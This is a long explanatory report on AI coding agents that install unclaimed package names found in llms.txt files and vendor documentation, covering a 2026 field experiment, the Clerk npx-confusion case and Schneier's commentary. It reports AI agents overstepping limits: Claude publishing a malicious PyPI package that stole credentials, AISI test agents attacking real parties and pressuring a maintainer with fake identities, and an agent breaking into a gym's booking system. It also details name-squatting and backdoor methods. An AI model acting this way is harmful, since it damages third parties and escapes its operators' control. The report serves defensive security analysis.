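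The 97% also comes from a different population. Ahrefs's customers include all sorts of businesses, most of which have no software for a developer to install. The study counted only llms.txt, not llms-full.txt, where an install command is more likely to appear. On the other hand, a request shows only that a program fetched the file, and Linehan notes that many bots may never act on what they fetch. Linehan also leaves open whether Claude Code's requests were mostly for developer documentation, as Mueller's explanation would suggest.

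Even if the 97% did apply to the 120 files with unclaimed names, three or four of them would have had at least one request in a month, and an attacker may need only one agent at one large company. webhosting.today made a similar argument in June in response to the objection that AI systems rarely request these files. It added that low traffic is to be expected, because an agent that opens a file only when a user's task calls for it leaves far fewer traces in a server's logs than a crawler that visits every site.

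The researchers' own tests provided more direct evidence. 三村 reports that, across five model setups and two command-line agents, agents given a task with only a vendor's name sometimes looked up the official documentation on their own and installed an unregistered package. Agents at real companies later installed the researchers' test packages. This suggests that some agents do follow instructions in llms.txt files, although the same command may also appear on a vendor's ordinary web pages, where an agent could have read it.

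### How many sites publish one

By autumn 2026 llms.txt was common among technology companies but still fairly rare elsewhere. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, added the two standard addresses for these files to its July crawl and describes the results in *What is actually inside llms.txt*. The latest large count is in Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026), which covers the most popular domains as of 18 September.

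| Survey | What it checked | Share with a file |
|---|---|---|
| Linehan, May 2026 | 137,210 domains that use Ahrefs's analytics | 28% |
| webhosting.today, June 2026 | 589 web hosting and infrastructure companies | 19% |
| Common Crawl, July 2026 | 6.6 million addresses, mostly at randomly chosen sites | 9% |
| Rankability, September 2026 | The 10,000 most popular domains | At least 8.3% |
| ai.rud.is, September 2026 | 100 cybersecurity companies | About 35% |

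These figures measure slightly different things. Common Crawl's 9% is a share of addresses, and some sites had both files. Rankability couldn't tell whether 4,211 of its 10,000 domains had a file, but kept them in the total. Among the rest, 14% had one.

Many sites block automated requests, sometimes by accident. In the cybersecurity census, Cisco had an llms.txt file, but its servers returned it only to a plain command-line request. They blocked requests from a web browser and from all the AI agents that ai.rud.is imitated.

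Many of the files have little to do with software installation. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found that plugins had produced two thirds of the 584,107 files in the July crawl. These plugins are usually add-ons for site-building systems such as WordPress, and their output can be little more than a list of the site's pages. One security company's file, for example, had 970 links, including one to every page that grouped its blog posts by tag. Such a file is of little use to an agent, but it probably contains no install commands. Even among the cybersecurity companies' files, ai.rud.is classified only two as mainly directing agents to technical documentation. The total number of llms.txt files is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which comes mostly from the minority that belong to software vendors.

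### Files that nobody checks

A wrong name can stay in a file for a long time because few people at the company look at it. The ai.rud.is cybersecurity census found that the file of the networking equipment maker A10 Networks sent agents to a password-protected test version of the company's website. Fidelis Security's file contained every section twice and ran to 474 KB. Anyone who opened either file would probably have noticed the problem.

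webhosting.today had warned about this in June, two months before the scan. In addition to the missing signatures, it looked for any sign that somebody was monitoring the 110 files it had found at hosting companies. It read the documentation of three major WordPress security products, Wordfence, Patchstack and Sucuri, and found none that described checking what an llms.txt file says. Plugins had written 28 of the files, and in some cases perhaps nobody at the company knew the file existed. Nine were larger than 150 KB, and the largest was 727 KB, far too long for anyone to review by eye.

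This evidence is only suggestive. An outsider can't see whether a company compares versions of the file internally, and webhosting.today says that its findings concern what security vendors document, not what their private tools may do. It also reported no cases of tampering.

The main concern at webhosting.today was that an attacker would edit a company's file without anyone noticing, so the site recommended an alert for any change. Such an alert would not have caught the errors in the August scan, because the text of the file stays the same when a domain lapses or a stranger registers a package name. To notice, a company would have to regularly look up every name in the file and check who owns it. The site came close to this when it also recommended checking the file's links every quarter, because a dead one is "an acquisition opportunity for whoever registers what you abandoned".

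Others were already collecting the files by then. The busiest research crawler in the May traffic that Linehan studied was called `prompt-injection-survey/1.0`.

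## August 2026: the test packages that agents installed

An attacker could register these unclaimed package names. Hertz and colleagues registered a handful of them to find out whether anyone would install the packages.

### What the test packages did

Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers wrote test packages for Python and Node. When a machine ran code from one of them, it contacted the researchers' server. This message, usually called a callback, is better evidence than the download counts Lanyado and Eriksen had to rely on, because it shows that a machine ran the code and could reach the internet.

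The test packages also sent back the process chain, the record of which program had started which, although 三村 describes them as reporting only that an installation had happened. The researchers seem to have taken little else. By 三村's account, they did not break into any system, leave anything running on the machines or steal data. They withheld the companies' names because repairs were still under way.

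Since the companies' names are secret, outsiders have to take the researchers' word for which ones responded, and 三村 attributes to Hertz the claim that the environments belong to Fortune 500 companies. Such identifications can be quite reliable, because many large companies own blocks of internet addresses, and a callback from one of those almost certainly came through the company's network. A callback from a rented cloud server or an employee's home connection is much harder to trace to a company.

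### The first hour

According to 三村, one Fortune 500 company responded within four minutes and a second within the hour. This reconciles reports that appear to disagree about how quickly the first callback arrived. Tom's Hardware says it took four minutes, while TechRadar says less than an hour and the passage that Schneier quotes has a Fortune 500 company responding "within an hour".

Over time the researchers received a few dozen more callbacks, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. The number of companies may be smaller, because one company can produce several callbacks. Scaling the figure up to all the unclaimed names in the scan would not give a sensible estimate, because the researchers had good reason to register the names they thought agents were most likely to install.

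The first callback arrived within four minutes of publication, which is a little suspicious. If 40 callbacks had arrived at random over four weeks, the average gap between them would have been about 17 hours, and the chance of the first arriving within four minutes would have been about 0.4%. Even if all 40 had arrived within two days, the chance would have been only about 5%. So unless the researchers were lucky, something made installs more frequent right after publication.

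The early callback from a large company could have come from an automated job that had been trying to install the missing package for weeks. The job would have failed until the researchers registered the name, then succeeded on its next attempt. An agent working on a schedule or an ordinary build server could behave like this. The callback could also have come from a security scanner. Registries announce new packages publicly, and some companies automatically fetch and run them to look for malware, which would produce an early callback.

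Tom's Hardware attributes the first callback to an AI agent. The process chain behind that callback would show whether this is correct, but the accounts of the experiment link the chains only to the callbacks as a group.

### Scanners that install everything

An accident at Anthropic shows how many downloads a new package can attract without help from documentation. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a security test in which Claude came across a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Claude created an account on the real registry and published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen real systems downloaded it in the roughly one hour it was available.

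One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, whose scanner routinely installs packages to test them for malware. The scanner ran the package's code, which stole the company's credentials. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out that Claude did not contact the 15 systems and had no information about them. The systems retrieved the package during their normal operation.

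If 15 systems can download an obscure package in an hour, a few dozen callbacks over a longer period don't by themselves show that anyone was following a vendor's instructions. The comparison is imperfect because those 15 systems downloaded the package but may not all have run its code. A better control would be a second set of test packages under names that appear in no documentation, since their callbacks would show how many to expect from scanners alone.

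Security companies may also have found the names in the same files where Hertz found them. In Linehan's study for Ahrefs, 12% of the fetches of llms.txt files came from companies and researchers studying the files, including tools that check them for errors. Most of these tools presumably never install anything, but a researcher looking for unclaimed names might well install a package to see what it does.

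### What a process chain can show

The researchers' case therefore depends heavily on the process chains. The chains below are simplified examples of what a test package could find.

| What happened | Process chain |
|---|---|
| A developer typed the command | terminal → shell → npm → test package |
| Claude Code ran the command | terminal → shell → claude → shell → npm → test package |
| A build server ran the command | build service → shell → npm → test package |
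| A scanner installed the package | scanning service → npm → test package |
| A scanner used Claude Code to examine the package | scanning service → claude → shell → npm → test package |

(The shell is the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs.)

A chain with `claude` in it rules out both a conventional scanner, which has no reason to start a coding agent, and a developer who typed the command in an ordinary terminal. The researchers collected chains that named Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, so agents had launched at least some of the installs that produced callbacks. This is the study's most important result, and neither Birsan's experiment nor the download counts could have shown it.

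It does not rule out the last row of the table. Security companies also use agents, and an agent examining a suspicious package may install it on purpose. The top of the chain would normally show this, but many scanners and agents run inside containers, which are isolated environments with their own list of programs. A package inside a container can't detect what started the container, so the chain may begin with the agent and look the same whether or not the agent was examining the package.

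The chain also doesn't show where the package name came from. The agent may have read it in an llms.txt file, on an ordinary web page or in the user's request, or it may have installed every package on a dependency list that a colleague wrote long ago. Claude Code also lets users run their own commands by typing an exclamation mark first, which can produce much the same chain as a command from the model. If the test package's name appears only in one vendor's documentation, it probably came from there, but a person could have read it first.

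The chain also identifies the program but not the model behind it, which may come from another company. Users can connect Claude Code and Codex to other companies' models, and Hermes works with models from many providers. A chain that contains `codex` is therefore good evidence that someone used OpenAI's program, but weaker evidence of how a particular OpenAI model behaves.

These points make the chains less conclusive about agents, but the callbacks may also understate the problem. An agent can add a package to a project's list of dependencies without installing it. When a build server later installs everything on the list, the chain contains no agent, even though an agent chose the package. An agent can also run commands inside a container while staying outside it, so the package can detect the commands but not the agent.

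Some installs would have produced no callback. A sandbox without general internet access may allow the download from the registry but block the message to the researchers' server. npm 12, released about a month earlier, would also have prevented callbacks from any test package that relied on an unapproved install script.

### The laboratory test

Unlike the process chains, a laboratory test lets the experimenter see the whole session: the task, the pages the agent opened and the commands it ran. In the researchers' test of five model setups, agents given only a vendor's name sometimes found the documentation and installed the unclaimed package.

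The user did not have to supply a link, a package name or a command. A developer who asks an agent to add Acme's charts to a web page gives it about as much information, and would not know that the agent was about to open a file containing a mistake.

The test doesn't establish how often this happens. 三村 says that there were such cases, which would be true whether one session in a hundred or nearly all of them ended with an install. An average over the five setups could hide large differences, as it would have in the tests of Cursor CLI, where the model and the wording of the request changed how often the agent searched. Any rate would apply only to vendors whose documentation contains an unclaimed name, which the scan found on about 2% of domains.

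Other laboratory results suggest why agents might do badly here. In *AI Coding Agents Cannot Tell Good Setup Instructions from Malicious Ones*, guillermopower found that agents are very good at catching misspelled package names. They corrected blatant errors, such as `tranformers` for the Python package `transformers`, in essentially every run. When a project's list of dependencies contained a subtler error, such as `aiohtpt` for `aiohttp`, they caught it in all 270 runs. But the same agents almost always installed packages from an untrusted registry if the setup instructions specified one.

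guillermopower's explanation is that the models have memorized the correct names of popular packages. If so, this ability would be useful against only a few of the errors in the scan, mainly those that misspell a well-known package. A name like `acme-charts` isn't a misspelling of anything. It looks exactly like the name Acme would choose, and the agent has found it on Acme's own website, so there is no familiar name for the model to compare it with.

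Together the two experiments make a fairly strong case that the danger is real. In the laboratory, agents given only a vendor's name arrived at an unclaimed package name, and in the field, agents installed packages published under such names. But the laboratory test did not involve real companies' work, and the field experiment did not show how the agents got the names. The evidence would be stronger if a company that had installed a test package published the log of the agent's session.

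### What the callbacks leave out

The most obvious missing figure is the share of callbacks that came from agents. Schneier's excerpt says that agents "were involved", which could mean three of the 40 callbacks or 37. The podcast AI Security Ops gives the title of the researchers' own write-up as *Data Became Code: AI Agents Installed Unowned Packages Inside Fortune 500s*. That title places some of the agents at Fortune 500 companies, but the published numbers don't include a separate count for those companies. A table listing the type of company and the program that launched the install for each callback would settle both points without naming anyone.

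Nobody knows how many agents declined. An agent that refused to install the package because it was a day old would have left no trace on the researchers' server, and neither would an agent whose user stopped it. The experiment counted only installations, so it can't support a claim such as "most agents install whatever the documentation tells them to".

The same gap affects Hertz's claim about supervision. In the interview that Schneier quotes, Hertz says that agents treat vendors' documentation as "ground truth" and that the humans supervising them don't question it either. That may well be right, but a callback looks the same whether a person read the command and approved it, approved it out of habit or never saw it. If people approved most of the installs, companies need prompts that show who published a package and when, but better prompts would make no difference if nobody saw the command.

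The researchers may already have part of the answer, because an operating system usually records the full command that started each program, including its options. If the test packages collected these commands, a chain could show that somebody had started Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, or had launched an agent in a mode meant for scripts, where no person is present to answer prompts. A missing option would prove less, because users can also change an agent's permissions in a settings file or during a session.

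The results don't include a comparison with human developers. A person who copied the same command from the same documentation would have installed the same package. Birsan's packages ran inside more than 35 companies before coding agents existed, so a few dozen callbacks don't by themselves show that agents have made things worse. A fair comparison would also have to account for the share of install commands that agents now run. If they run 80% of the install commands at these companies and account for 80% of the callbacks, each command they run is no more likely to install a test package than one run by a person. Agents could still increase the total danger by installing far more packages than people would.

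Hertz and colleagues could probably narrow several of these gaps with data they already have. They would need the agents' own logs to count the agents that declined, because that number isn't recorded anywhere else.

### The makers' silence

Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research did not respond to requests for comment before the publication of the news report that Schneier quotes, and none appears to have commented publicly since. Their silence doesn't show whether the researchers are right. A company might reasonably reply that its agent asked for and received permission, or that the customer had turned off the safeguards. The published results could not rule out either claim.

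It is still a loss, because Anthropic and OpenAI are best placed to supply the missing numbers. When a company uses their models directly, every install command passes through their servers before reaching the customer's machine. If their privacy commitments allow it, they could count how often a model requests a package only a few days old and how often the user refuses. Nous Research probably has less data to offer, since Hermes is open-source and many of its users connect it to other companies' models.

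Anthropic almost certainly knew about the general danger. Its review of the PyPI accident is dated 30 July, a month before the first press reports of Hertz's experiment. In the PyPI accident, Claude published the malicious package rather than installing it, but in both cases the vulnerability was a document with instructions for developers to install a package that nobody had registered.

### Running code on strangers' machines

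The researchers ran their code on other companies' computers without asking. Birsan could limit his tests to companies that allowed them, because he took each package name from a particular company's software and could expect that company to install the package. Hertz and colleagues took their package names from vendors' documentation, and the people who follow it are mostly the vendors' customers. Acme could permit tests on its own systems, but not on those of everyone who uses its charts. Nobody could have listed the affected companies in advance, so the researchers could not have gotten consent from all of them.

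The best argument for going ahead is that no other method would have produced the result. The scan had shown only that the names were available, and a laboratory test would not have shown what agents do outside a laboratory. Without callbacks, vendors and AI companies could have dismissed the problem as theoretical. Registering the names also prevented attackers from taking them while the researchers held them.

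The argument against the test packages is that a company has a right to decide what runs on its machines, even if the code is harmless. Security staff who find an unknown package can't know that it is harmless. If it contacts an outside server during installation, it looks just like the first stage of an attack, and they may spend days investigating it. Recording the process chain also collects data. If the chain includes the full commands, it can contain file paths, project names and sometimes passwords typed as part of a command.

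US prosecutors would probably not bring charges. Since May 2022, the Department of Justice's policy has been not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, provided they try to avoid harm. But the policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it doesn't apply in other countries. A package on a public registry can run anywhere, so its publisher can't choose which country's law will apply.

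On balance, the experiment seems defensible, mainly because the researchers collected so little. They could have made it less intrusive by sending back only the names of the programs in the chain, not the full commands, and by including a plain explanation and a contact address for anyone who investigated the package. Such choices matter a great deal, as the PyPI accident showed when a package published for a test stole a real company's credentials within about an hour.

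Researchers who register an unclaimed name also remain responsible for it after the experiment ends. If they delete their project from PyPI, anyone else can register the name, and the vendor's old instructions may still be in circulation. The safest course is to transfer the name to the vendor or keep an empty package there for as long as people and agents might still look for it.

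## The Clerk case, July and August 2026

Hertz and colleagues were too late to register at least one of the names they found. Clerk, the login service, had told readers of its documentation to run `npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`. The command was genuine and came with Clerk's own package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`. But Clerk had never registered a package with the same name as the command, and somebody else registered one in July 2026.

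### The command on Clerk's page

`@clerk/eslint-plugin` searches websites built with Next.js, a JavaScript framework, for private pages and functions that don't check whether the visitor has signed in. A second program in the package, the Bulk Fixer, adds the missing checks throughout a project. Clerk suggested it for migrations and large cleanups, repetitive work that developers often give to agents.

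On 6 July, the version of Clerk's page for agents had the install command, `npm install --save-dev @clerk/eslint-plugin`, near the top. Anyone who followed the page in order would have installed the right package before reaching the Bulk Fixer. But the Bulk Fixer has its own section far down the page, with a link to it near the top. There, Clerk mentioned that the package includes the program, then gave the bare `npx` command without a reminder to install the package first. An agent searching the documentation for a way to add sign-in checks could easily have read only that section.

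### How npx finds a command

A package and its commands can have different names, according to *npx*, npm's manual page for the tool. A package's author lists its commands in `package.json`, and a command name can't contain a slash, so it can't have a prefix such as `@clerk/`. Anyone could therefore register a package under the name of Clerk's command, and the prefixes that GitHub recommended in 2021 don't prevent this.

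V.M. (2026), in *npx Used Confusion and It’s Super Effective*, a post for the security company Lupin & Holmes, traced the search through the source code of npm 11. When someone gives npx a bare name, it looks in these places, in order:

1. the current project's folder of installed commands, then the same folder in each directory above it
2. the folder of commands installed for the whole machine
3. the packages installed in the project, then those installed for the whole machine
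4. the cache where npx keeps packages it downloaded earlier
5. the npm registry

In the first two steps, npx looks for a command named `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`. If it finds none, it looks for a package with the same name. This works for many tools, including V.M.'s example, `cowsay`, because the command and the package share a name. Clerk's command is in a package named `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, which the npx command doesn't specify.

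The result depends on where the command runs and when:

| Where someone runs the command | What npx found before the registration | What npx found afterward |
|---|---|---|
| In the project, with Clerk's package installed | Clerk's Bulk Fixer | Clerk's Bulk Fixer |
| In a fresh copy of the project, before installing its packages | Nothing | The stranger's package |
| On a build server that skips development tools | Nothing | The stranger's package |
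| In another folder, outside the project | Nothing | The stranger's package |

The third row follows from Clerk's install command, in which `--save-dev` marks the package as a development tool. Many build servers leave such tools out when they prepare a finished website. The mistake in the fourth row is easy to make for a person with several terminal windows open, or for an agent that has changed folders during a long task. The same problem can occur in a repository that holds several applications. If only one of them has Clerk's package, npx may not find the command from the top folder, because it searches upward and not down into the applications.

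Two developers could therefore find that they had typed the same line from the same official page and not understand why only one of them had a security incident.

npm introduced npx's confirmation prompt in version 7, partly to protect people who mistype a name. The source code that V.M. reproduces shows how weak this safeguard is for agents. If npx detects that it is running on a build server or without an interactive terminal, it prints a warning and installs the package without waiting for an answer. Many coding agents run commands without an interactive terminal. Once the package is in the cache, npx can run it again without a prompt even in an ordinary terminal.

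Clerk also offered a version of the command ending in `--dry-run`, which previews the changes without writing any files. This would have given no protection against a stranger's package, because npx passes any option after the command's name to the program it is about to run, and by then the package's install scripts could already have run.

### The other names like it

Researchers had known about this weakness for about two years. SafeDep, a software security company, traces the finding to a developer called alxndrsn, who showed in August 2024 that a stranger could register the name of another package's command and have npx run the stranger's code. npm rejected the report because the behavior was "consistent with documented expectations". The npx manual page does describe it, but a developer copying a command from Clerk's website has little reason to read the manual first.

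At a bug-hunting event in January 2024, V.M.'s team found an npx command in a company's published code, registered the missing package and showed that the package could run code. The company closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability, because it thought nobody would install such a package. The team continued, received callbacks from machines that had installed it, and eventually got a $30,000 reward. The team named the technique "npx confusion" in a talk at the DEF CON security conference in August 2025.

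Eriksen made the largest public measurement. He began searching for such commands after he came across `npx mikro-orm-esm` in the documentation of MikroORM, a database library. He registered 14 of the missing names in July 2025 and more in January 2026, 128 in total. By then the packages had 121,539 downloads over seven months, an average of 3,903 a week.

Three names made up 79% of the downloads:

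| Name that npx looked for | Package that contains the command | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| `openapi-generator-cli` | `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli` | 48,356 |
| `cucumber-js` | `@cucumber/cucumber` | 32,110 |
| `depcruise` | `dependency-cruiser` | 15,637 |

These are established tools, and the first two, like Clerk's, have a prefix in the package name but not in the command. Downloads of the whole set fell around Christmas. Eriksen takes this as a sign of real use, which is reasonable because security scanners keep running over the holidays.

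Eriksen estimates that every release attracts 60 to 100 downloads from scanners and mirrors. The 14 names for which he gives separate figures had 108,161 downloads in total. The other 114 had 13,378, or about 117 each, which scanners and mirrors could account for if each name had one or two releases. The busiest day was 16 January 2026, with 4,236 downloads. Scanners may explain much of that peak too, because he registered most of the names that month. V.M. calls all the downloads "executions", which overstates the evidence.

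A few popular names would have given an attacker thousands of chances, but most would have given almost none. Clerk's command was probably closer to the second group, because its sign-in rule was still experimental and developers would use the Bulk Fixer only once or twice per project. A build server, by contrast, may run a testing tool like Cucumber several times a day. The closest comparison is `mikro-orm-esm`, which no other npm package mentioned and which people would mostly have found in documentation. It was downloaded 314 times in about six months. Some of those downloads came from scanners, but any of the others could have been to a developer's machine with company credentials on it.

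### What the stranger's package did

OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious open-source packages, lists versions 7.7.7 and 8.8.8 of `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`. The Open Source Security Foundation's automated analysis flagged both on the evening of 24 July 2026. Amazon's security scanner, Amazon Inspector, added findings on 4 August.

Amazon describes the scripts only for version 8.8.8. That version had no working code apart from two install scripts, and the main file named in its description was missing. One script ran before installation and the other after. Both sent the user name, machine name, current folder and time to an address at requestrepo.com, a service that records the requests it receives. The connection was unencrypted, so anyone able to watch the network traffic could have read the data.

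In the package's OSV entry, Amazon describes it as a "reconnaissance probe". That fits what the package did better than OSV's broader category, "malicious code", or the term live malware, which some press accounts used. Amazon reports no theft of passwords or keys, no second program to download and no attempt to stay on the machine. From the information the package sent, the publisher would mainly learn whose machine had installed it and perhaps which project that person was working on.

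Security researchers collect much the same information. On 12 August, a few weeks after the Clerk package appeared, someone published 21 npm packages, most named after commands from Google-related packages. The packages sent out the machine's name and some technical details, which SafeDep calls the standard pattern for demonstrating dependency confusion. The publisher labeled them as security research, linked to the sources of the names, and removed all 21 within about four hours.

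The Clerk package may have come from someone similar. The address it contacted included `depconf`, presumably short for "dependency confusion", followed by the package's name, which would suit someone testing many names at once. The high version numbers also fit dependency confusion, but they would be pointless against Clerk's command because there was no private package of that name to outrank. This suggests that the publisher used a ready-made template and may not have thought much about npx.

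None of this shows good intentions. A criminal choosing companies to attack would want to know who had installed the package, and might write the same script. Unlike the 21 packages in August, this one also collected the user name and the folder, and Amazon mentions no label or explanation. Whoever controlled the name could have replaced the probe with something that stole credentials, and npx normally fetches the latest version. It is fair to call a package "malicious" if it sends out people's details without asking, but there is no public evidence that this one did further damage.

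It is also unclear whether Clerk's exact command would have run the scripts. According to npm, npx exits with an error if the package it finds doesn't declare a command. The code V.M. reproduces indicates that npx determines the command before it installs anything. OSV's entry doesn't establish whether the stranger's package declared one. If it didn't, `npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection` would have failed without running the scripts, but an agent might well have then tried `npm install clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`, which would have run them on any machine that allowed them.

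Amazon's entry also labels the package a "typosquat", but the package's name exactly matched the command Clerk had published. A scanner that examines only the package can't detect this match.

### Who registered the name

According to most accounts, an outsider registered the name. 三村 writes that a third party had registered it before the researchers came across it during their investigation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, writes in a note that the researchers registered it themselves.

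The Clerk package is much more likely to have come from an outsider than from the researchers. According to the report that Schneier quotes, the researchers' test packages recorded the process chain. Amazon lists four pieces of information that the Clerk package sent, and the process chain isn't one of them. It would be strange for researchers studying agents to leave out the one item their study depended on. They also described the package as malicious and said they had discovered it, which would be a serious deception if it were theirs.

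The dates are less helpful. OSV's entry is from 24 July and the researchers reported their results in August, but they could already have been registering names in July.

The Cloud Security Alliance may have merged two parts of the story, since the researchers did register a handful of other names. The mistake is easy to make because the researchers write of the Clerk command, in a passage that a reader quotes beneath Schneier's post, that "the only thing missing was the name in the registry". That was apparently true when Clerk wrote the page, but on its own the quotation suggests that the name was still free when the researchers found it.

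Nobody has publicly identified the outsider, and it is not known how they found the name. They could have read Clerk's documentation, as Hertz did, or taken the name from the list of commands in Clerk's package, which anyone can look up in the registry. SafeDep found that 18 of the 21 names in the August case matched commands listed that way. If the Clerk name came from such a list, correcting the documentation earlier would not have stopped the outsider from registering it, though fewer people and agents would have looked for it.

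### Clerk's correction

Clerk changed its documentation after it was told of the problem. By 1 September, according to 三村, the instructions named `@clerk/eslint-plugin` explicitly as the package that the command comes from. npm has an option for this, which would give:

`npx --package=@clerk/eslint-plugin clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`

The `--package` option specifies which package npx should use. If Clerk's package is in the project, npx can use that copy. Otherwise, it fetches the package from the registry under Clerk's prefix. The command then leads to Clerk's code in all four situations in the table, including the three that used to end in an error or with the stranger's package.

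The correction did not require a new Clerk release or a change to npx. But it reaches only people and agents who read the current page, and the old line remains in any build script, tutorial or skill file it was copied into. That line will be unsafe on machines without Clerk's package as long as a stranger can publish a package under the command's name. Eriksen and SafeDep both advise software makers to register the names of their commands as well as their packages. Clerk could have done so for free before 24 July, but afterward it would have needed npm's help to get the name.

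## September 2026: Schneier's post and the responses to it

Schneier posted about the experiment on 4 September 2026, after it had been in the news for several days. He wrote only three sentences of the post. The rest is a passage from a news report and a remark by Hertz, so readers can easily credit Schneier with other people's claims.

### What Schneier wrote

Schneier is a cryptographer who has written about security for specialists and general readers since the 1990s. His 2025 essay with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, lists his affiliations as the Harvard Kennedy School and the software company Inrupt. He took no part in Hertz's study, and his post adds no evidence to it.

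Schneier begins by calling AI coding agents "not yet trustworthy". He then quotes a passage covering the scan, the callbacks and the process chains, and predicts that "this kind of thing will be exploited." Next, he tells readers to think of SolarWinds-style supply-chain attacks. The post ends with Hertz's remark, which begins "The trust model is broken".

The researchers' findings are narrower than Schneier's judgment. They found unclaimed package names in vendors' files, and agents were among the programs that installed packages under such names. Whether this makes agents untrustworthy depends on what one expects of them, and no experiment can settle that. Schneier's present-tense headline is accurate if it means such installs happen, but nobody has measured how common they are.

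His prediction has no date or number, and "this kind of thing" is ambiguous. It could cover any stranger who puts unwanted code under a name from a vendor's documentation, which somebody had already done with Clerk's command six weeks before the post. The mention of SolarWinds suggests a much bolder claim, that an attacker will use such a name to get into many companies at once.

Hertz also goes further than the study in saying that agents are spreading through every layer of companies' systems and that "today's guards don't cover it". The experiment tested no security products, and a sandbox or npm 12's block on install scripts would stop some of these attacks. A startup preparing to launch may also have a commercial reason to find existing products inadequate. Calling the trust model "broken" suggests that it used to work, but public registries never guaranteed that a name in Acme's documentation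 would belong to Acme, and people did whatever checking there was unevenly.

Arno Nym, one of the first commenters, called "not yet trustworthy" an "interesting way to put it" and added a smiley. "Not yet" does sound hopeful, and some of Schneier's earlier writing was much less hopeful.

### Agents that do not check

In April 2025, Schneier wrote a single sentence about package hallucination in *Slopsquatting* (2025), saying that attackers were uploading malware under package names that coding assistants invent. A year later, Churilov's count found some malware under such names but no rush to register them. This is a reason not to expect the September prediction to come true quickly.

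That October, Raghavan and Schneier made a fuller argument using the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of how a pilot in combat repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. An agent goes through a similar loop, but many of its observations come from web pages and documents that an adversary may control. They concluded that today's agents "act without verification". They also described a trilemma in which an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. Checking everything would make an agent slow, because in their view AI cannot do the checking itself.

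Much of this applies to unclaimed names. An agent that installs `acme-charts` relies on a line of text it has not verified. Raghavan and Schneier also warned that fixing hallucination would not be enough, because an agent can read its sources accurately and still do what an attacker wants.

The trilemma, however, seems too pessimistic for this case. An ordinary program can look up in the registry when a package first appeared and who published it, which should add very little time to an install. This check would reveal if a package was only two days old, though it would not prove the package safe.

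Raghavan and Schneier wrote that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". A reader called A Nonny Bunny objected that people are unreliable too, yet shops and hospitals work fairly well. The reader has the better argument for package installs, because a company can put a check between the agent and the registry without waiting for a trustworthy agent.

In the summer of 2026 Schneier wrote mostly about a different failure, which he calls genie behavior. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) uses the term for an AI system that tries to comply with a request in a way no reasonable person would have meant. That summer, an agent in Australia assigned to book a gym class broke into the gym's system and removed somebody else's reservation. "We're seeing a lot more of this kind of genie-like behavior," Schneier said in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s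 Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

On 21 August, two weeks before Schneier's post on coding agents, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) applied the idea to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In 10 of the institute's 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Schneier read the prompt, which the institute had published, and concluded that the models had broken no rules but "found loopholes in the rules".

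Both posts are about agents and supply chains, but the agents did nearly opposite things. The institute's agent went far outside what anyone expected of it, while an agent that installs `acme-charts` takes the most conventional route, looking up the vendor's instructions and following them. A reasonable developer might do the same, so this is not genie behavior by Schneier and Raghavan's standard, and Schneier did not use the term in the September post. "Trustworthy" in that post seems to mean what it did in the 2025 essay. Because the agent does not check, it can cause harm without doing anything strange.

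Schneier worries more about other AI dangers than this one. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), from 30 September, he wrote that he was "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology" than about AI acting on its own. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026), an essay based on a talk from 7 August, distinguishes three cases: people hacking AI systems, people using AI to hack other systems, and AI systems hacking on their own. He considers the first less important than the other two. Registering an unclaimed name to catch agents belongs to the first case, because the attacker exploits an AI system and needs no AI to do so. The essay appeared on his blog ten weeks after the post on coding agents, with the ranking unchanged.

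Schneier returned to unverified downloads in October. In *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), he shared research on edited copies of AI models that anyone can download. People often want these copies because they no longer refuse requests. But whoever edited the model may also have hidden a back door in it, which stays inactive until a chosen phrase or date appears. Like a software package from a stranger, the model can do everything the user wanted and still be dangerous.

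### The SolarWinds comparison

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. In 2019, intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds' systems. They installed a program on the servers that built Orion, and it added a back door to the finished software. From March 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly signed and distributed the infected updates.

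Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed an update containing the back door. It stayed dormant for about two weeks, then reported which organization it had reached so that the intruders could choose which ones to pursue. The operation was discovered only in December 2020, when the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network. In February 2021, the White House said the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

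Schneier's comparison works well for trust. Orion's customers installed the update because it came from SolarWinds, and an agent installs `acme-charts` because the name is in Acme's documentation. Keeping software up to date and following official instructions are both good advice. In both cases, a single supplier connects the attacker to many companies that may have nothing else in common, and the code starts running inside their networks, behind the defenses against outsiders.

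Even the first step can look similar. The probe under Clerk's command name could have helped its publisher choose victims, much as the back door in Orion helped the SolarWinds intruders choose theirs.

The main difference is that the attacker doesn't have to break into the vendor, whereas the SolarWinds intruders had to enter a software company and stay hidden there for months. Registering an unclaimed name is free, and The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes the method as working "not through hacking, but by simply registering a package name". People with far less skill than an intelligence service can do that, and Acme's security staff would find no trace of the registration on Acme's systems.

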